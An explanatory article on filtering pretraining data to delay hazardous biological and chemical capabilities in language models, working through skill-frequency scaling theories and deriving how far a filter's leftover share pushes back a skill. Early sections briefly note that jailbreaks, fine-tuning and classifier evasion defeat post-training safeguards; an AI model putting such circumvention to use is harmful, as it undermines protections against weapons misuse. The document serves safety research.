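# Filtering pretraining data to delay hazardous capabilities

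## What would it mean for filtering to delay a hazardous capability?

Pretraining data filtering removes selected material from the text on which a language model first trains. Developers have long filtered that text for quality, and some now also filter it for safety, to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A filter that caught every relevant passage might leave the model permanently without that knowledge. Real filters miss some passages, and a larger model trained on more text may learn enough from them to gain the capability. In that case, filtering has only delayed it.

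According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

### Why developers look to pretraining

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The dataset used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens.

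Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each token in an enormous corpus from the tokens before it, and after every batch of text an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Each adjustment is called a training step. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Post-training then shapes the base model for use, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more specific set of text. Chatbots learn to refuse dangerous requests during post-training.

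Most safeguards are applied at that later stage or after it, when the knowledge is already in the weights. Rathi and Radford (2026) review these safeguards in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal training) and fine-tuning both defeat refusal training. Unlearning methods, which try to remove a subject from a finished model, fail after a few steps of fine-tuning on that subject. Only a developer who keeps the weights private can use classifiers to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and people find easy jailbreaks for those too.

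The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor how people use the copies or recall them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undid earlier attempts to make such models tamper-resistant.

Filtering acts before the model has learned any hazardous knowledge that would need to be hidden. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a post on the developer Anthropic's research blog, gives this as the reason for filtering the training data. Filtering also takes little compute. The most compute-intensive filter that O'Brien and colleagues built used 0.83% of the compute that went into training the model. However, the developer must decide what to remove before pretraining, the most compute-intensive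 stage, and a bad decision may mean training again from scratch.

Developers already filter pretraining data, but often for content less dangerous than hazardous capabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicate text, sexual content and personal data among the material filtered out, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for the future. Several large developers have mentioned filtering for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that described precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. The usable evidence therefore comes from a handful of research experiments.

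### Smooth loss, sudden skills

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Researchers usually report the average loss over many tokens.

The loss depends mostly on scale: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the compute $C$, which is the count of arithmetic operations that training takes. Training costs roughly six operations per parameter per token, so $C \approx 6ND$. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in each of the three, as long as the other two do not hold it back. For parameters the law is

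$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076},$$

with $N_c$ a constant, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. For compute the exponent is smaller still, about 0.050, and ten times the compute takes off only some 11%. On logarithmic axes these curves are straight lines. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theory text of 2026, adds a floor below which the loss cannot go, and treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, because the slope differs from one setting to another.

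A model can learn a subject without a noticeable change in its overall loss curve. If one token in a thousand requires some knowledge of virology, and the model's loss on those tokens drops by 1.0 as it learns the subject, its average loss falls by only 0.001.

Progress on a single task can be much less smooth than the average. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it, a pattern the paper calls emergence. On simple arithmetic, mostly sums with three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations (13 billion parameters), and then scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models jumped on the same test at about $10^{23}$ operations.

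Some of this suddenness may come from the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose objection *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, argue that all-or-nothing metrics make steady improvement look like a sharp jump. For example, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) presents tasks on which the jump remains under a continuous metric. Whether the improvement is sudden or gradual, one can measure delay by choosing a score and finding the scale at which a model passes it.

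Wei and colleagues stress that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, and that better data may allow smaller models to acquire it. Filtering is an attempt to do the reverse, changing the data so that a hazardous ability emerges only in larger models. Some theories of scaling specify how emergence depends on data, proposing that a model learns skills in order of how often the training data require them. Under these theories, a skill made rarer by filtering would emerge only at a larger scale.

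### What a filter removes and what it leaves

A typical filter consists of a classifier and a threshold. The classifier, usually a small model, scores each document on how likely it is to belong to the forget domain, the subject the developer wants to remove. The filter drops every document that scores above the threshold. The retain domain consists of the subjects that should remain intact.

Reading a whole corpus with even a small model takes time, so O'Brien and colleagues first screen documents with a list of 6,178 technical terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be sent on to the classifier. Rathi and Radford score individual tokens instead of whole documents. Training then ignores the model's error on each flagged token or, in a stricter version, also replaces the token with a blank. They support this approach partly with the example of GPT-2,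 an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. A document filter can remove such a phrase only by removing the whole document.

Recall is the share of the targeted documents (or tokens) that the filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed documents that belonged to the forget domain. A lower threshold removes more of the targeted text and usually more of everything else. In the text mixture used at the end of training, O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removed about 5% of documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and about 2% at 0.5.

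For the question of delay, the useful quantity is what stays behind. Call it the leftover share,

$$r = 1 - \text{recall}.$$

Suppose a corpus has one million documents, of which 1,000 teach some hazardous procedure. At a high threshold, the filter removes 2,000 documents, 900 of them hazardous. Recall is 90%, precision is 45%, and $r = 0.10$, so 100 hazardous documents remain. At a lower threshold, the filter removes 20,000 documents, 990 of them hazardous. Recall is then 99%, precision is about 5%, and $r = 0.01$, so ten hazardous documents remain. Raising recall from 90% to 99% therefore cuts the number of remaining hazardous documents tenfold, but it also removes about 18,000 more harmless documents. The procedure appears in one of every 1,000 documents before filtering, and in about one of every 100,000 after filtering at the lower threshold.

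Actual filters can reach this range, at least in tests on labelled documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list alone on two sets of such documents and measured recall of about 98% on both, which puts $r$ near 0.02. Precision was 58% on one set and 44% on the other.

The accuracy of such a figure depends on the labels. The expert labels in this case came almost entirely from scientific papers. The team added rewritten versions (as lectures, exams and articles) and a sample of web pages labelled by another model, but the measured recall would still not reflect hazardous material in a form unlike any of these. Chen and colleagues ran into a mismatch of this sort. The classifier that did best on their synthetic test documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second check on real pretraining text, and the model's score on weapons-related questions rose slightly. They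 suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. The leftover share a developer quotes is therefore an estimate, and the true value could well be higher.

### Knowledge and capability

Filters target hazardous knowledge, which consists of facts and procedures. The worry, however, is about hazardous capability, the ability to help someone complete a harmful project. Besides knowledge, this takes planning, working out why a step failed, and fitting advice to the person's equipment and skill.

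Tests mostly measure the first of these. O'Brien and colleagues say that their main benchmark, which uses multiple-choice questions, does not measure the capability directly, since that might also require interpreting images and using tools. Even the facts it tests are proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous than the hazardous knowledge but related closely enough to stand in for it. People also face physical obstacles, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much these still hold them back.

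How much filtering delays a capability depends on what else the model lacks. A capability that needs several skills appears only once the model has all of them. If factual knowledge comes last, delaying it delays the capability by the same amount. If the model is still very poor at diagnosing failed experiments, removing the facts adds no delay until that skill improves. Users can also get around the filter by supplying the facts themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions well when given the relevant passage.

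Rathi and Radford point out that the ideal filter would remove text that improves a dangerous capability, whereas their classifier-based filter removes text about the subject. Some passages that improve the capability may be about something else, and these get through the filter without counting towards $r$.

The argument for filtering is strongest for precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn scientific and engineering facts from a small part of the corpus, so that removing this part makes a real difference, and that propensities such as toxicity do not depend on precise knowledge in the same way. They offer this hypothesis to explain why earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had mixed results and sometimes left models easier to attack.

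### Never, or only later

A filter delays a skill if the skill appears at a larger scale than it would have without the filter, and prevents it if the skill never appears, however far the developer scales up. Prevention is conceivable if the filter leaves none of the hazardous data ($r = 0$) and the model has no other route to the same knowledge, but any leftover data still gives the model something to learn from.

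A single trained model cannot show whether filtering has delayed a capability or prevented it. GPT-3, trained with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, failed to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when given one worked example in the prompt. Its developers thought that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, but Google's PaLM, a model of the same broad type, later beat chance with about eight times the compute. Filtering was not involved in this case, but a chance score from a filtered model would likewise leave open whether more compute would produce the capability. To tell delay from prevention, researchers need filtered and unfiltered models at several scales, over a range wide enough to see whether the filtered ones catch up.

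"Later" also needs a unit, and there are four in common use.

- **Training data or steps.** With $r = 0.01$, a model must read about a hundred times as much text to come across the procedure as often as before. If the number of encounters is what counts, the delay in tokens is about a hundredfold.
- **Parameters.** Here the delay is the ratio between the sizes of the smallest filtered model and the smallest unfiltered model that have the skill.
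- **Compute.** Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, a skill that needs ten times as much of both needs a hundred times the compute. Rathi and Radford use a related measure, the compute slowdown: the compute spent on the filtered model, divided by the compute with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on the forget domain.
- **Calendar time.** This is what matters to anyone who hopes to use the delay to prepare, and it depends on how fast developers scale up.

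The growth of the largest training runs gives a rough way to convert a delay in compute into years. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 2020, and the largest runs probably passed $10^{26}$ in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert assessment. Compute therefore grew some 320 times in five years, or a little over threefold a year. At this pace a tenfold delay in compute lasts about two years and a hundredfold delay about four. These figures probably overstate the delay, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. They also apply only to developers who filter, since a competitor who trains on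 the full corpus gets the capability on the original schedule.

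## How do skill-frequency models say when a skill appears?

Estimating a delay from the share of hazardous data left after filtering requires a rule that links how often a skill is needed in the training data to the scale at which a model acquires it. Skill-frequency models provide such a rule, in which the most frequently needed skills are learned first. They were developed to explain why the average loss falls smoothly even though individual abilities can appear abruptly. In these models, the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps.

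### Knowledge in discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, set out the theory that later skill-frequency models build on. They suppose that what a network knows comes in indivisible units, or skills, which they call quanta after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. One skill might be retrieving a fact, and another carrying out an algorithm.

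The theory rests on three hypotheses:

1. Prediction breaks down into a list of separate skills. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which skills it has.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Scaling up adds further skills from the same list.
3. The frequencies with which prediction calls for the skills follow a power law.

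To put the third hypothesis into a formula, number the skills by rank, with $k = 1$ for the most frequent. The use frequency $p_k$ is the probability that a randomly chosen training example calls for skill $k$. (For a language model, an example is one token to predict, together with the text before it.) Then

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)} \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The larger $\alpha$ is, the faster the frequencies fall. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth skill is 25 times rarer than the first, and the hundredth is 25 times rarer than the tenth.

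The smooth loss curve follows from this in a few lines. Suppose that each example calls for one skill, that the loss on it is $b$ while the network lacks the skill, and that it drops to $a$ once the network has it. A network with the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k > n} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k.$$

The last sum is the probability that an example calls for a skill the network still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

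$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

So the loss falls towards the floor $a$ as a power law in the number of skills learned, with exponent $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a network that has learned ten skills still lacks the skill needed in a little under a third of examples. That share falls to about 13% with 100 skills and about 5% with 1,000.

The jumps soon become too small to see in the average loss. In this example, learning the hundredth skill lowers the average by only about 0.05% of the gap between $b$ and $a$. The power law also holds under some changes to the set-up. If the network starts by guessing tokens according to their overall frequency, so that rarer skills begin with a higher loss, Michaud and colleagues still get a power law with a small logarithmic correction.

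### What limits the number of skills

The derivation so far does not include scale. Michaud and colleagues add it by asking which resource runs out first, and they give a separate rule for each resource.

Suppose data and training time are plentiful and the network is small. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $c$, a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $n = N/c$ skills, and the loss above its floor falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Frequency matters only because it determines which skills fill that room. Under these assumptions, the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models would put $\alpha$ at about 0.08.

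A large network may instead run short of data. Michaud and colleagues assume that it must see some minimum number of examples of a skill, $\tau$, before it learns that skill. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $D p_k$ that call for skill $k$, so the network learns the skill once

$$D\,p_k = \tau, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D = \tau / p_k.$$

If the threshold $\tau$ is 1,000 examples of a skill and the skill comes up once in a million training examples, the network needs a billion training examples to learn it. A skill half as frequent needs twice as many. Under the power law for $p_k$, the last skill learned from $D$ training examples has rank $n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss above the floor falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

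An earlier theory by Marcus Hutter, which Michaud and colleagues call the closest to theirs, in effect sets the threshold at one occurrence, so a network learns any feature that appears in the training set. This also produces a power law on average, but individual results vary widely because a small sample may or may not contain a given rare feature. Results vary less when the threshold is well above one.

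Training time is the remaining limit, and it applies even when data are unlimited. Only a share $p_k$ of the examples in each batch help the network learn skill $k$, so Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of steps needed to learn it is proportional to $1/p_k$. This gives the same exponent as for data, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

Increasing the parameters therefore adds more skills than increasing the data by the same factor. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a model with ten times the parameters holds ten times as many skills, and its loss above the floor falls to 40% of its previous value. With ten times the data, a model learns only about five times as many skills, and that loss falls to 52%, because each further skill is rarer than the last.

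### A task built to fit the theory

Nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text or their frequencies, so Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on a network trained on an artificial task in which they knew both. The task combines many versions of a puzzle called sparse parity, in which the network must determine whether a few particular bits in a string contain an odd or an even number of ones.

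A small version has three subtasks and six puzzle bits, preceded by three control bits that show which subtask applies. Suppose subtask 2 depends on the puzzle bits in positions 1, 4 and 6, and subtask 3 on those in positions 2, 3 and 5. If the control bits are 010, subtask 2 applies. With puzzle bits 100110, positions 1, 4 and 6 hold 1, 1 and 0, which makes two ones, so the answer is "even". If the control bits are 001 and the puzzle bits stay the same, subtask 3 applies. Its positions hold 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is "odd". The network isn't given the positions and must learn them from examples. Learning them for subtask 2 doesn't help it learn them for subtask 3.

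Parity suits the theory because partial knowledge doesn't help predict the answer. Knowing any two of the three relevant bits gives no information about the answer, since the third can always reverse it.

The full experiment had 500 subtasks, each depending on three of 100 puzzle bits. The team set the subtask frequencies to follow the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. They trained networks with one hidden layer, the row of computing units between input and output. They varied the number of parameters by setting the width of this layer between 10 and 500 units. They varied the amount of data by training a wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of between 10,000 and 5 million examples. They also tracked the loss through single training runs of 200,000 steps, drawing a new batch of 20,000 examples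 at each step.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones. Each subtask also had an approximate minimum amount of data and an approximate minimum network size, below which the network did not learn it. The total loss, however, fell smoothly, close to a power law in all three resources. The results for network size were the noisiest, possibly because the random initial parameters influenced which subtasks a small network learned.

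The exponents matched less well. The time to learn a subtask grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of the expected $p_k^{-1}$, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. The total loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45, against a predicted 0.29. Faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of this gap, since using 0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction to about 0.35. The rest may be due to the finite number of subtasks. The formula assumes an endless tail of rarer skills, but the loss approaches zero once the network has learned all 500 subtasks, which steepens the curve near the end.

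Michaud and colleagues also varied $\alpha$. The exponent for parameters was below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large, and they suspect that a wider network is easier to train in addition to having more capacity. The exponent for data was higher than predicted at small $\alpha$. However, the number of subtasks learned grew roughly as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ with the amount of data when they included subtasks that a network learned after its total test loss had passed its lowest point. This supports the threshold rule, which the theory uses to predict when a given skill appears.

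The problem with steps also appears in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which finds that the Quantization Model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for steps. This means that real models tend to learn the list of skills faster than a $1/p_k$ rule would allow.

### A model with an exact solution

The Quantization Model assumes that skills appear suddenly and that the time a skill takes to appear is inversely proportional to its frequency. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives both properties from how training changes a network's parameters.

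They start from the same parity task and simplify the network until they can solve its equations exactly. For each skill $k$, let $g_k$ be the function that gives the right answer on subtask $k$ and zero on all other subtasks. Their model adds these functions together:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k b_k\, g_k.$$

The model has the skills built in, and training only has to increase their strengths. The strength of skill $k$ is the product of two adjustable numbers, $a_k$ and $b_k$. These numbers represent two successive layers of a network, because a signal that passes through two layers is multiplied by a weight in each. Nam and colleagues call the model multilinear because its output is linear in each set of parameters when the other is fixed.

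Write $R_k = a_k b_k$ for the strength of the skill, and scale it so that 0 means absent and 1 means fully learned. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ start out equal and small, and training proceeds in very small steps on unlimited data, then

$$\frac{dR_k}{dt} = 2\eta\,p_k\,R_k\,(1 - R_k),$$

where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

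$$R_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{1}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k t}}.$$

The S-shape comes from multiplying $a_k$ and $b_k$. The effect of changing one number depends on the size of the other, so training adjusts each slowly while the other is small. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this dynamical feedback. At first both numbers are small and the skill barely improves. As they grow, each speeds up the other's growth and the skill rises quickly, until the remaining error becomes small and progress levels off.

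The skill reaches half strength when the exponential term cancels the starting term, which happens at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln\!\left(1/R_k(0) - 1\right)}{2\eta\,p_k}.$$

For skills that start at the same strength, this half-rise time is proportional to $1/p_k$, as Michaud and colleagues had assumed. With a learning rate of 1 and a starting strength of 0.01, a skill needed in one example in ten reaches half strength at about time 23, and a skill needed in one example in a hundred reaches it at about time 230. The time a skill takes to rise from 5% to 95% also lengthens in proportion to $1/p_k$. The more frequent skill makes this rise between times 8 and 38, and the rarer one between times 83 and 377.

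A lower starting strength lengthens the wait before a skill rises, which makes the rise look more abrupt. If the more frequent skill starts at one millionth instead of one hundredth, it doesn't reach half strength until about time 69, but the climb from 5% to 95% takes no longer. When starting strengths are low and the skills' frequencies are far enough apart, the model finishes learning one skill before it noticeably begins learning the next, which Nam and colleagues call stage-like training.

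Even if some abilities improve gradually instead of following an S-curve, rarer skills still take longer to learn. Nam and colleagues also solved a version of the model in which a single number replaces the product $a_k b_k$. In this version, the strength of a skill is $1 - e^{-\eta p_k t}$, which starts to rise at once and then flattens out. The total loss follows the same power laws, and the time a skill takes to reach any given level is still proportional to $1/p_k$. Reaching half strength, for example, takes $\ln 2 / (\eta p_k)$.

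### The exponents, including compute

Nam and colleagues use the multilinear model to derive the same exponents as Michaud and colleagues for parameters, data and training time, and they add error bounds and conditions on how plentiful the other resources must be. They also derive an exponent for compute, which they define as the number of parameters multiplied by training time.

With a fixed compute budget, a developer must choose between a bigger network and a longer training run. In this skill-frequency model, the best choice is to train just long enough to learn the last skill the network has room for. A shorter run leaves parameters unused, and a longer one adds no skills. Reaching the skill of rank $k$ requires parameters proportional to $k$ and training time proportional to $k^{\alpha+1}$, so it requires compute proportional to $k^{\alpha+2}$.

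| Scarce resource | Amount needed to reach the skill of rank $k$ | Exponent with which the loss falls | Exponent if $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $k$ | $\alpha$ | 0.40 |
| Training examples | $k^{\alpha+1}$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | 0.29 |
| Training time | $k^{\alpha+1}$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | 0.29 |
| Compute, with the best split | $k^{\alpha+2}$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+2)$ | 0.17 |

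The exponents hold only approximately for a finite model. In a simulation with 50,000 skills and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss over time departed visibly from the predicted power law, because the simulation left out the skills beyond the first 50,000, which make up a considerable part of the total when $\alpha$ is so small. Nam and colleagues derive a correction that fits better. If the theory applies to language models, their measured exponents also suggest a small $\alpha$.

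### Predicting five skills from one

Because a real network does not start with the right functions built in, it needs extra time, examples and units to discover which bits matter. Nam and colleagues therefore added one adjustable constant for each of these three resources. They set each constant by training a network on a single skill, then checked whether the same value predicted the emergence of five skills in a network trained on all of them.

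The network had two layers, with 1,000 hidden units except where the team varied the width. Each skill depended on three of 32 bits, and the skill frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha = 0.6$. The most common skill therefore accounted for about 59% of the examples and the fifth most common for about 4.5%, a ratio of 13.

For training time, the fitted constant was 1/22, meaning the network learned 22 times more slowly than the model with built-in skills. With this one correction, the model's curves for all five skills began to rise at about the same times as the network's. The network then took longer than the model to finish learning each skill, because its hidden units each contributed part of the answer and learned at different speeds. Its rise was therefore a sum of several S-curves rather than a single one.

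For data, the fitted constant was 800 examples per skill, which corresponds to the threshold $\tau$. At the frequencies in this test, the first skill would need a training set of about 1,350 examples and the fifth about 17,700. Unlike the Quantization Model, this model gives a network some strength in a skill below the threshold. With 400 of the 800 examples, for instance, the strength is 0.29. The actual networks learned less from a small number of examples than the formula predicts, and their transition was more abrupt. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise among the many examples of common ones.

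For network size, the constant was four hidden units per skill, so the model predicts that a network with ten units will learn the first two skills at full strength, the third at half strength and the rest not at all. In nine of ten sample runs, the third skill reached a strength between 0.52 and 0.92, though one of those nine networks learned almost nothing of the second skill. In the tenth run, the network learned the fourth skill fairly well and the third not at all. A network with too few units for all the skills therefore tends to learn the more frequent ones, but not strictly in order of frequency.

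The team also checked the timing in a small one-block transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with $\alpha = 0.9$. The time each of five skills took to reach 5% strength grew as $k^{\alpha+1}$, so the fifth took about 21 times as long as the first. The proportionality to $1/p_k$ therefore does not depend on the simpler architecture.

These predictions are good for so little fitting. However, they cover only five skills, whose frequencies differ by a factor of 13 (21 in the transformer experiment), while hazardous knowledge may be many thousands of times rarer than the common skills in a corpus. Both teams also built the task to match the theory. Their results show that networks can behave as skill-frequency models describe when the data have the right structure, but not whether ordinary text has that structure.

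### What the models take for granted

Three assumptions carry most of the weight: skills are independent, each example uses one skill, and frequency alone decides the order of learning.

Independence means that learning one skill neither helps nor hinders learning another. The parity task guarantees this, because its subtasks share no useful structure. Scientific knowledge does share structure, so knowing chemistry helps a model learn biochemistry. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might make more sense to picture skills as a network of dependencies, in which some must be learned before others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also says that the theory leaves dependencies between skills and their composition largely unexplored. Dependencies could make a rare skill appear later if it requires prerequisites, or sooner if the model has already learned related skills.

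Other theories start from such links. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a "Domino" model, in which the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of training steps. The hundredth skill therefore appears after ten times as many steps as the tenth, compared with 25 times as many in the Quantization Model with $\alpha = 0.4$. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists further alternatives, including the finding that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

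If each example uses one skill, the total loss is a sum over skills, and learning each skill produces one sharp drop in loss. Michaud and colleagues call such examples monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, but they recognise that many examples in natural text probably draw on several skills. The theory can partly accommodate this. A task that needs several skills of similar frequency should improve suddenly, while one whose skills lie far apart in the ranking should improve gradually. But a capability that draws on several skills has no single rank, so its frequency is harder to specify.

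This assumption also depends on skills being discrete, which Michaud and colleagues consider probably their riskiest claim. They grant that a smooth underlying process might explain gradual improvement more simply than many hidden jumps.

Frequency alone determines the order in which skills appear only if all skills take up the same number of parameters, need the same number of examples and reduce the loss by the same amount on each example that requires them. The parity task meets these conditions because every subtask involves three bits. Outside this task, a single fact and a long laboratory method could differ greatly in all three respects. A difficult skill that needs ten times as many examples would appear as late as an easy one that is ten times rarer.

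The Quantization Model also simplifies how parameters and data combine. It treats them as separate limits, and the tighter limit determines how many skills a network has. In practice, as Michaud and colleagues point out, larger networks also learn more from the same data, so extra parameters can partly make up for a shortage of examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces the two limits with a joint law, in which the number of skills depends on both network size and the amount of unique text. It presents the law as a smooth interpolation between the parameter-limited and data-limited cases, since the original derivations do not settle what happens when both resources are scarce.

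If the assumptions hold, we can estimate how often a skill would help with prediction in the training corpus and use the theory to forecast the scale at which the skill should appear. Michaud and colleagues suggest this use. Changing the corpus changes that frequency and therefore changes the forecast.

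## How far do these models say a filter moves a skill?

Filtering makes a skill rarer in the training data, so skill-frequency models predict that the skill will appear at a larger scale. The published models don't include filtering, so the result below is a new derivation from their equations that neither team reported. Filtering multiplies the required scale by a factor that depends on the leftover share $r$ and, for parameters and compute, also on $\alpha$.

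### From leftover documents to frequency

If a skill has use frequency $p$ in the full corpus and the filter leaves a share $r$ of the documents that teach it, the frequency falls to about $r \cdot p$. The exact figure is slightly higher because the filter also shrinks the corpus. If it removes 5% of all text, the new frequency is $rp/0.95$, a small correction compared with a tenfold or hundredfold drop.

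This step assumes that the model learns as much from each leftover document as it would have without the filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) makes the same assumption when it treats a filtered model as equivalent to an ordinary model whose only forget-domain data are the documents the filter missed. The paper compares filtering with a method that steers what a model learns about the forget domain into a separate set of parameters. When that method failed to detect 20% of the forget data (144 million tokens), the rest of the network learned only as much as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 such tokens, so the effective leftover share was about 0.13%. Under the paper's assumption, a filter that missed the same data would have a leftover share of 20%.

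### The multiples

For data, the threshold rule $Dp = \tau$ becomes $D' r p = \tau$ after filtering, so the corpus must grow by

$$D'/D = 1/r.$$

The number of training steps needed is proportional to $1/p$, so it also rises by $1/r$.

Parameters take one more step, because network size matters through rank. A skill whose frequency falls from $p$ to $rp$ drops from rank $k$ to the rank $k'$ where skills of frequency $rp$ sit:

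$$k'^{-(\alpha+1)} = r\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k'/k = r^{-1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.083$ and $r = 0.01$, the 1,000th skill drops to about rank 70,000. About 69,000 more skills now come before it, and the network needs room for all of them, so it must be about 70 times larger.

With the best split of compute between parameters and training time, the multiple for compute is the product of the multiples for each:

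$$r^{-1} \times r^{-1/(\alpha+1)} = r^{-(\alpha+2)/(\alpha+1)}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Recall | Leftover share $r$ | Data or steps | Parameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 90% | 0.1 | 10 | about 8.4 | about 84 |
| 0.083 | 99% | 0.01 | 100 | about 70 | about 7,000 |
| 0.083 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 1,000 | about 590 | about 590,000 |
| 0.4 | 99% | 0.01 | 100 | about 27 | about 2,700 |

The value 0.083 comes from Pythia, a family of open language models. Michaud and colleagues measured how its loss falls with size and found that exponent for the six smaller models they tested. They left out the largest, which did not fit the curve. They used the value 0.4 in their parity experiments.

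A separate estimate gives a similar result. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* fits a curve for very large networks trained on a limited amount of text, in which the loss falls with the amount of text at an exponent of 0.125. If that exponent is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, then $\alpha$ is about 0.14, and a filter with 99% recall multiplies the compute by about 5,600 instead of 7,000.

For any $\alpha$, the compute multiple is between $1/r$ and $1/r^2$. With a smaller $\alpha$, frequencies fall more slowly down the ranking, so more skills have frequencies between $p$ and $rp$, and the filtered skill drops below all of them.

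The figures for training steps are the least certain. In Michaud and colleagues' parity experiments, learning time grew as $p^{-0.81}$, which would reduce the hundredfold delay at 99% recall to about 42-fold. With a network 70 times larger, training would take about 2,900 times the compute. Under the Domino model in *Physics of Skill Learning*, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the network still learned skills in order of frequency, steps and parameters would both rise about 70-fold, and compute about 4,900-fold. The choice of model therefore changes the compute multiple by a factor of about two, and at 99% recall the multiple stays in the thousands.

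How developers scale matters more. The compute figures assume that they choose the best balance of network size and training time for reaching this skill. Under the widely used Chinchilla recipe, developers increase parameters and training tokens at similar rates, so a run with a hundred times the data also has a network a hundred times larger and uses 10,000 times the compute. A developer whose training run is already a hundred times longer than the skill originally required needs only a larger network, which takes 70 times the compute.

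A filter's recall is an average over the forget domain, but the delay for each skill depends on how many of that skill's own documents remain. Suppose overall recall is 99%, but the classifier misses 5% of the documents for the 10% of skills it detects worst. Those skills are delayed 20-fold in data and about 320-fold in compute, far less than the 100-fold and 7,000-fold that the overall recall implies. Conversely, a capability that needs several filtered skills cannot appear until the model has learned all of them, and the last one learned may be the one that the filter removed most thoroughly.

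### A shift by the same distance at every scale

In the exact solution that Nam and colleagues derived, a skill's frequency and the training time appear only as the product $pt$. A skill with frequency $rp$ therefore has the same strength at time $t$ that the unfiltered skill had at time $rt$:

$$R_{\text{filtered}}(t) = R_{\text{unfiltered}}(rt).$$

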